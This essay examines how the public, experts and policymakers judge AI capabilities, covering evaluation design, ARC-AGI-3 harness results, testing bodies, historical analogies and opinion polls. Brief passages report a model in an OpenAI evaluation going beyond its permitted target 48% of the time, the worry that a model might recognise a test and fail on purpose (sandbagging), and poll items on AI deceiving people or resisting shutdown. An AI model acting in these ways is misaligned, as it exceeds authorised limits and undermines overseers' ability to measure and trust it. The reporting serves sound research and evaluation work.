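# What the public and policymakers believe AI can do, and how independent testing and historical comparisons shape those beliefs

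## Capability, evaluation and historical comparison: the basic terms

People outside AI laboratories hold very different beliefs about what artificial intelligence can do, and legislators write laws and set budgets based partly on these beliefs. A belief is an overestimate if tests show that a system can do less than the believer thinks, and an underestimate if they show that it can do more. The best check on either is an independent evaluation, in which an organization other than the developer designs, runs and reports the test. Evaluations vary in how independent they are, because the testers may still rely on the developer for money, access to the system or permission to publish.

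Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. New models arrive every few months and few people can keep up with the tests, so many argue from history instead, comparing AI with the Y2K bug, the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic or the nuclear arms race. They are usually arguing for or against a preparedness measure, an action that a government or company takes before a harm occurs to prevent or limit it. Examples include testing rules, restricted release and urgent software repair.

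### What "capability" means

Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions (tools, time, computing budget, instructions), whether or not its users ever see it do so. Default performance is what users get from a product without changing the settings or paying more. Propensity is researchers' term for how a model tends to behave when it could act in several ways, such as telling the user about a problem or hiding it. Economic effect is what happens to output, prices and jobs once people use the system.

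People often confuse an AI model's capability, its propensity, the performance of a product built on it, and its economic effects. "AI can't do my job" often describes a default product, while "AI will take my job" infers an economic effect from a capability. Each needs its own kind of test. For propensity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, describes an evaluation that OpenAI built and ran itself. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. These figures measure what the models did, so the 0% does not show that Astra lacks the skill to do it. For economic effects, researchers need human subjects. They treat the AI's help as an intervention, like a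 drug in a trial, and measure what difference it makes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes such studies from capability evaluation.

### The parts of an evaluation

To interpret a test result, an outsider needs to know about the tasks, harness, elicitation, budget, scoring and report. One result from September 2026 illustrates all six unusually well because the testers ran the same model under two sets of conditions and published both.

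A task can be closed-ended, where the model picks from given answers, or open-ended, where it has to produce something new. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. ARC Prize scores models on games it keeps private, because a model that had seen the answers in training would do well by recalling them. A benchmark has what researchers call construct validity if its tasks measure the ability they are supposed to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) announced a paper on construct validity in language model benchmarks. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed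 mechanics and closed-ended goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

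| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best by choosing its instructions, settings and tools, and sometimes by giving it extra training. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low, as it recounts in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game where no model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its conversation, the two features in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score,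 but ARC Prize's own runs in September, with a different model, support the main point. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. It cites work by METR, another testing body, in which differences in elicitation changed the results on some agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

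Budget means the time, computing power, money and number of attempts that the testers allow. The table shows that spending more does not always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra's best run was also its cheapest, perhaps because a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer moves. For this model and these games, the harness affected the score far more than the effort setting did. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points.

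Scoring needs a rule for success and usually something to compare with. ARC Prize records whether a player finishes and how many actions the player uses. For its human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because this median excludes people who never finished the level, the baseline is probably somewhat harder to beat than an average person. Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. When answers can't be scored by a mechanical rule, as with essays or legal advice, a person or another AI model has to grade them. Carro and colleagues warn against using a grader from the same family as the model being tested, because models tend to favour their own output.

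The last step is the report, which gives the model version, the test conditions, the uncertainty and the failures. ARC Prize labelled both of its results, but much of the news coverage dropped the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still about an eightfold rise, so people were right to see a big jump, but those who saw a rise from almost nothing to perfect had compared results from different test setups.

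### Why "it can" is firmer than "it cannot"

A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do that task, whatever later tests show. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, but the harness or instructions may instead have been poor, or the budget too small. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that evaluations set a lower bound on capability but cannot set an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have got the best out of a model.

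Barnett and Thiergart's main example is old but very clear. A benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common programming error in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. The model succeeded in 5% of cases. Researchers on a project called Naptime then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several. Anyone who had planned on 5% being the limit would have been badly wrong, even though the model was the same. Barnett and Thiergart add a less familiar worry, that a future system might recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

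A failed test can underestimate a system and still be useful evidence. Where the danger is human misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that testers were managing it in practice. It seems reasonable to give a failure more weight the harder the testers tried, and to report when the test was done. A successful test can also mislead. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real work isn't drawn from that set, so assuming the result carries over could overestimate the model.

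### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a publicly funded government body that tests frontier models for present and future dangers and publishes assessments of trends across models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) notes that the institute's researchers are somewhat removed from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models and their safeguards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Around the same time, an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Associated Press' *Staff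 at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and had stopped publishing its research. Some work with its name on it still comes out. In October its partner Scale AI, a private company, released a 600-question chemistry benchmark, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

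METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. It publishes its measurements and its assessments of companies. Donors, including UK AISI, fund it. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them.

Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, publishes data on AI progress and runs benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the organization's largest donor by far is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The OpenAI projects include the development of FrontierMath.

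ARC Prize tests how efficiently AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks and publishes scores that it has verified on its hidden games. Individuals, foundations and AI laboratories fund it, and five of the laboratories sponsored ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize states that sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden games and no say over when it publishes.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that this kind of measurement happens in the same ecosystem as the models and under the same incentives. This criticism applies more to some of these five than to others. Company sponsorship is a more direct tie than free access, and a government tester answers to political leaders instead.

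### Where people learn about AI

Few people read the results of this testing themselves. Most learn about AI from their own use, the news, company statements, experts and demonstrations.

People's own use of AI feels like the most reliable of these sources, but it mostly shows them the default product, and they misjudge even that. METR's *Why donate?* mentions a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. News reports can leave out the conditions of the tests they cover, as happened with Astra's 99.9%. Company statements often contain information that nobody else has, but they come from people with something to sell. Maike Osborne, an Oxford professor, argues in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Maike Osborne* that evidence rarely settles disagreements between experts because there is too little of it and it is poor. A demonstration,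 such as the sped-up video of Sol solving puzzles that OpenAI published with its July post, shows that something happened at least once, but not how often the same attempt fails.

### How to test a historical analogy

A historical analogy is an argument that the present case will or should go the same way as a past one because the two are similar in some respects. Gentner's *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* describes the intuition behind all analogies, which is that two situations with substantial parallels will have further ones. This is often correct, but the parallels people notice may have nothing to do with why the past case turned out as it did.

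The best-known study of historical analogies in government is Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which asked whether American leaders reasoned from history when they decided to intervene in Vietnam on a large scale in 1965, or only used it to justify decisions they had reached on other grounds. Using interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents, Khong concluded that analogies shaped the officials' thinking, and that three of them can explain the choices they made: Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 in the hope of avoiding war; Korea, where American troops fought from 1950 to 1953 to save the South from a communist invasion; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated France in 1954. Munich and Korea were arguments for intervention, though Korea was also a reason to limit it, because China had entered that war. Dien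 Bien Phu was an argument against intervening at all. Khong also found that policymakers often use analogies poorly, and drew on cognitive psychology to explain why.

After the Vietnam War ended, officials began to use it as an analogy too. Hornstein (2021), in *"Afghanistanization;" the Obama Administration's Use of the Vietnam Analogy*, describes how often officials under President Obama cited the war when they discussed Afghanistan.

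Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught a course at Harvard on using history better, on the view that policymakers will draw on analogies regardless. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) came out of it. The method, as Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises it, is to write down the similarities between the past case and the present one, then the differences, then what follows from each, and to do this for several past cases instead of one. For comparisons with AI it helps to add an explicit question about causes, which gives five steps:

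1. Name the past case exactly, with its dates and its outcome.
2. State the likeness that the argument relies on.
3. Identify the cause that produced the past outcome.
4. Check whether that cause is present now.
5. List the differences, and ask which of them could change the outcome.

In the analogy between Munich and Vietnam, the past case is the agreement of September 1938, after which Germany seized most of what remained of Czechoslovakia and then invaded Poland. In both cases, a hostile power pressed on a weaker country while stronger ones decided whether to resist. On the usual account, the concession at Munich failed because Hitler wanted far more than the territory on offer. So the analogy held for Vietnam only if North Vietnam, or China and the Soviet Union behind it, had similarly large aims that a victory in the South would encourage them to pursue. Knowledge of 1938 could not establish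 whether they did in 1965. One difference was that the war in Vietnam was in large part a fight over who would govern a country that had been divided only since 1954.

The third step is usually the hardest, because a past outcome can have several possible causes and people tend to choose the one that suits their side. This is a good reason to compare several cases, as Neustadt and May do. An official in 1965 who thought only of Munich would have seen little to weigh. Considering Dien Bien Phu as well would have required the official to ask why France lost and whether the same reasons applied to the United States.

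## What surveys show the public believes AI can do

Researchers learn what the public believes about AI mostly from opinion polls, which mix three kinds of question. Some ask for factual beliefs about what AI is or does now, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers. Some ask for forecasts, such as whether there will be fewer truck drivers in 20 years. Many ask about attitudes, such as whether people are worried or want stricter rules. A test can show today whether a factual belief is an overestimate or an underestimate, and a forecast can be checked when its date arrives. Attitudes can't be checked this way, and people can share an attitude while disagreeing about what AI can do. One person may dislike AI because it makes mistakes, and another because it works well enough to take their job.

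### The gap between experts and the public

The best-known comparison of public and expert views is Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*. Pew, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for AI conferences.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Kind of question | Experts | Public |
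|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States | Attitude | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | Attitude | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for elections | Attitude | 11% | 9% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | Forecast | 74% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | Forecast | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | Forecast | 62% | 33% |

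The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, told people who work in AI that they probably expect it to create wealth and improve their lives, and that the American public probably strongly disagrees. That is a fair summary of the attitudes, but the public expects less of the technology than experts do on some questions and more on others. More experts than members of the public expect truck drivers to lose work, which suggests that experts think more highly of self-driving systems. But the public expects more job losses overall, and 40% of adults believe that AI will become able to think on its own, which 48% of the experts call unlikely.

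Attitudes also vary widely among people who presumably know the same facts. Among Pew's experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes a spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. People in Southeast Asia were more excited than nervous about AI, while North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. Much the same chatbots are available in Malaysia and Britain, so what AI can do is unlikely to explain the difference between regions.

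The answers about productivity are the best evidence in the Pew survey that the public has a lower opinion of AI than experts do. Only 17% of the public think AI is very likely to make people more productive, so many of the rest probably doubt its usefulness. But even these answers are forecasts about economic effects, which makes them weak evidence about whether the public or the experts are right about what AI can do.

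### What people think AI is and how it works

Answers to a question about "AI" depend on what the respondent has in mind. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and the other answers were more scattered. In the same survey, nearly two-thirds said that AI is advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), though some of them were presumably thinking of chatbots and others of robots.

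People also overlook AI that doesn't have a chat window. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites one survey in which fewer than half of Americans reported using AI products and another in which 99% used products that contain AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services, every week.

The most direct evidence on how people think chatbots work is an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full dataset, which the two organisations released. Asked what an AI system is doing when it answers a question, 45% of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses,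 and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

The options were a little crude. A chatbot with web search does look things up before it answers, so some of the 45% may have had that in mind. People can also understand how a chatbot works and still misjudge what it can do. Someone who correctly says that a chatbot guesses the next word may wrongly conclude that it can't solve hard mathematics problems.

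Mishra worries that people who picture a database will trust the answers too much. He cites the finding that only 51% knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. But that question partly tests vocabulary, since 21% took the word literally and thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked about errors in plainer words. They surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. About 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong, and 68% rejected the idea that AI connected to the internet never makes things up. So most people seem to know that chatbots make mistakes, even if many misunderstand why.

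In the Wisconsin survey, about 49% of respondents agreed that generative AI, the kind that creates text or images, can produce reliable content, 26% that it can tell true from false, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. These statements are too vague to judge as true or false, since a system may be reliable at translating menus but not at citing court cases. Respondents had also just read, in a description of AI, that some of it works without human supervision, which may have affected their answers.

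The statement that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do" comes closer to what testers measure. About 42% agreed with it, and 33% disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's evaluation, which is evidence against the statement. But the model is from 2026, so nobody surveyed in October 2025 could have used it.

### Two quizzes and their answer keys

Quiz questions have right answers, so a quiz should show who overestimates AI and who underestimates it. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, asked 1,547 American adults to mark 20 statements true, false or "don't know". Ai2 dates the survey to late that year, but GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* gives the dates as 13 to 15 July. Only 16% reached the pass mark of about 60%, and Ai2's *America needs AI literacy now* concluded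 that most Americans are "AI illiterate".

Some answers that Ai2's quiz marked wrong as overestimates of AI would now be right. Ai2 marked 70% of participants wrong for believing that AI is a single program that can do a broad range of tasks, because at the time it held that AI programs could do only narrow, well-specified ones. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's company deeplearning.ai, reports that 79% got a question wrong by saying that AI can write basic software by itself. AI systems now do both. Ai2's page about the quiz is dated January 2023, several weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which could already write essays and simple programs.

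The headline figure of 16% is therefore no evidence about what people believe today, and it was shaky evidence even in 2021. The 79% did not necessarily have unusual foresight, since many may have been guessing or thinking of films. Ng himself leaned towards "don't know" on whether AI could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. He had contributed to research in which a system did about as well as humans, but such systems often do worse outside the laboratory. His answer seems sensible, because the question didn't specify the conditions.

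Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes a newer quiz, part of a poll for the Future of Life Institute that interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The quiz listed abilities and asked when AI would have each one, with options from "already can" to "never". 24% of people got at least 12 out of 16 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't feel emotions or run a successful company. Just under half gave the right answer on whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer did on whether it can act to avoid being shut down. By the poll's answer key, the public mostly underestimates AI, while the striking mistakes in Ai2's quiz were overestimates.

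Bryson Gillette cites no tests to support its answer key, and "deceive humans" could mean anything from a bluff in a game to a long-running fraud. The institute that sponsored the poll also has an interest in the results. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces the institute's campaign against superintelligence and cites polling to support it. In the poll, 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but the score may also partly measure worry, since people who already worry about AI are probably the most likely to have read about deception and resistance to shutdown.

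The poll gives a good reason to distrust self-rated knowledge. People who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert tended to hold views similar to those of the low scorers.

### LEAP and what the public expects next

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to fix several of these problems by asking for precise forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started it in June 2025 and puts new questions every month to experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By November 2025 the panel had 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. FRI found them through sources such as highly cited papers, conference lists, TIME's lists of influential people in AI and recommendations from other experts it had invited.

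Most of the experts on FRI's lists didn't take part. In the industry group, for example, only 57 of 1,640 did. FRI adjusts for this by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of expert. It also weights the public sample to match known characteristics of the US population. Members of the public spent a median of 29 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and because FRI ties pay to accuracy, they have a reason to think about their answers.

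Even after weighting, LEAP's public respondents may not be typical of Americans. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, and the questions may have differed, but LEAP's respondents may also be more positive about AI than most Americans.

In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the public forecast 10%. Murphy and colleagues say that experts expect faster progress than the public "on most outcomes". According to Stanford HAI, the public agreed with the experts on 9% of forecasts about capability and expected slower progress on 71% of the rest.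 The public therefore expected slower progress on about 65% of all these forecasts and faster progress on about 26%. For example, the public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a famous open mathematics problem.

These figures compare groups, but the forecasts of individual experts and members of the public overlap a lot. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert expects faster progress in about 58% of such pairs.

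Stanford HAI's list of highlights misreports one of LEAP's results. It gives the expert forecast for AI-assisted work as 80% of hours by 2030, but the correct figure, which appears later in the same chapter, is 18%. Someone who read only the highlights would think that experts expected eight times as much AI-assisted work as the public did, when they expected less than twice as much.

Other polls suggest that the public expects much faster progress. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% in the Bryson Gillette poll expected "expert-level AI" within two years. The poll defined this as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, including running original research projects without guidance. Yet about six months later, the median member of LEAP's public expected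 AI to take until 2037 to meet the much easier standard of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success.

The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile if both describe the same public. Before answering, the Future of Life Institute's respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to develop expert-level AI, which may have made it sound close. LEAP's participants get background information and past figures, and may earn more for being right. LEAP's answers probably reflect more thought, but I would not treat either set as settled public belief.

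### A vote share mistaken for a probability

In one LEAP question, FRI described three possible futures for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. People will probably disagree in 2030 about which of these has arrived, so FRI made the panel the judge. It asked participants to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each future as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress rather than a predicted share of panelists.

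A predicted share of votes is not a probability. One forecaster may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and therefore see no chance of a majority. Another may expect a unanimous panel, with a 23% chance that it chooses "rapid". Both might answer 23%. Critics pointed out the problem in November 2025, and by early December FRI had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

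Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Participants who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that participants only had to choose the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and added that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is reasonable, but if participants disagreed that much about what AI could do in 2025, their answers mix beliefs about the present with forecasts.

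The mistake doesn't affect LEAP's questions about benchmarks or work hours. FRI also avoided it in a later question by asking directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year, if it happens, at 2050.

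### Experts were too low as well

Experts usually expect more of AI than the public does, but even their forecasts have already proved too low on several benchmarks. This makes them an imperfect standard for judging the public's beliefs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from November and December 2025 that asked experts to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast almost five years early.

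A reader commenting on the post made the result look a little less dramatic by pointing out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2's 33% therefore means five solved, and the experts' forecast of 14% means about two. Earlier models had each solved just one, but they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by AI. The forecast was still far too low, but the gap was only about three problems.

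FRI reported in September 2025 that subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the best model then had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters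 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes, already in the range of the expert and superforecaster medians with more than seven months of the year left.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a panel like LEAP can track how individuals change their views, which one-off surveys cannot. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked participants how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

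These results don't show that experts underestimate AI on every question. Benchmarks measure capability, while many LEAP questions concern how much people will use AI, which also depends on habits, prices and law. Many of those forecasts run to 2030 or 2040, so nobody can score them yet. The leaders of AI companies may be overestimating how fast AI will progress. When LEAP began, they were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel disagreed.

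### Measuring beliefs about the present

None of these surveys asks people what AI can do today and scores their answers against tests from the same date. The two quizzes come closest, but Ai2's answer key went out of date and Bryson Gillette's doesn't refer to any tests. LEAP has precise questions and careful scoring, but it shows participants past figures, where they exist, before they answer. That helps them forecast, but LEAP then can't measure what they believed about the present before seeing the figures.

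A better survey would be fairly easy to design. In May 2026, for example, a pollster could have asked whether any AI system can correctly do a programming job that takes a skilled person three hours, four times out of five. METR's result for Mythos suggests that the answer was just about yes, at least for the kind of task METR uses. A second question could have asked the same about the chatbot the respondent uses. Many people may be right about their own chatbot and wrong about the best models, and a single question about "AI" can't separate the two beliefs.

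The pollster would have to score the answers against test results from the same few weeks, because a correct "no" in April could be wrong by June. The survey would also need to include tasks that the best models still fail, since otherwise people who believe every claim about AI would get a perfect score.

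## How using AI misleads people about what it can do

People who use AI have more direct evidence of what it can do than people who only read about it, but each user sees only a few models on a few kinds of task. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued on social media that this had divided people into two groups who talk past each other.

Karpathy describes two groups of people and argues that both accurately describe what they see. The first group tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and still judges AI by it. These people laugh at invented facts, and at viral videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode fumbles a question about whether to walk or drive to the car wash. The second group pays for the best coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming,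 mathematics or research. They watch an agent finish work they would expect to take days or weeks.

The first of Karpathy's two causes is the age and price tier of the model, which users often can't see. For example, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, concludes that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, about two years old by then, because it gave April 2024 when users asked where its knowledge ended. Users may not expect this, since it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. A model's statements about itself aren't fully reliable, but Karpathy also describes voice mode as a product that OpenAI had rather neglected.

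The other cause is that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Code suits this method well because a program either passes an automatic test or fails it. Nobody has an equally clear test for a good essay or good advice. Karpathy adds that companies put most of their effort into coding because businesses pay the most for it. Someone who uses the best subscription for emails and recipes may therefore notice little improvement.

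Karpathy was describing his own social media feed and didn't survey anyone. He is well placed to know how the models differ, but less so to know what most people believe or why. His account also explains underestimates of AI better than overestimates. A programmer impressed by a coding agent might expect too much of the same model in areas where it has improved less. Karpathy only touches on this when he jokes that the second group suffers most from "AI Psychosis".

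### From one answer to the next

Users can't try a model on every question, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the "human generalization function". Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question will probably expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but will conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. We judge other people's abilities the same way, and are usually right.

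To measure the function, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the dataset contains 18,972 examples. The researchers set aside 492 of these as a test set, in which each example combines the answers of at least eight people.

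For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well which answers would change people's expectations. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's expectations.

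The models didn't fit the pattern. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about saving and consumption but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about another player. In both cases, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

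Errors like these can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. People who have seen the first model's limits use it only for arithmetic, so its answers are always right. People who have seen the second do multivariable calculus trust it with all mathematics, and if they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

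Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. For each question they calculated

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is a person's belief that it will answer correctly, from 0 to 1, and *α* is the weight on the model's wrong answers. They then averaged the results and rescaled them so that 1 is the best possible score. An *α* of 1 suits a user who will rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong. An *α* of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% confident, as a doctor might. GPT-4 had the highest of the eight scores at the first setting, 0.569, and the lowest at the second, 0.379. The researchers conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse because people trust them too widely.

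I think this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated those scores from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. They also used the small language model's predictions of people's beliefs rather than new answers from people. Because this setting puts so much weight on wrong answers, the scores imply that people would give every model a slightly over 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it actually got wrong. The results are good evidence that people couldn't tell which questions a model would fail, but much weaker evidence that the biggest models misled them most.

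In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose a more specific explanation: people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. The adults did worse on harder problems, but ChatGPT failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty.

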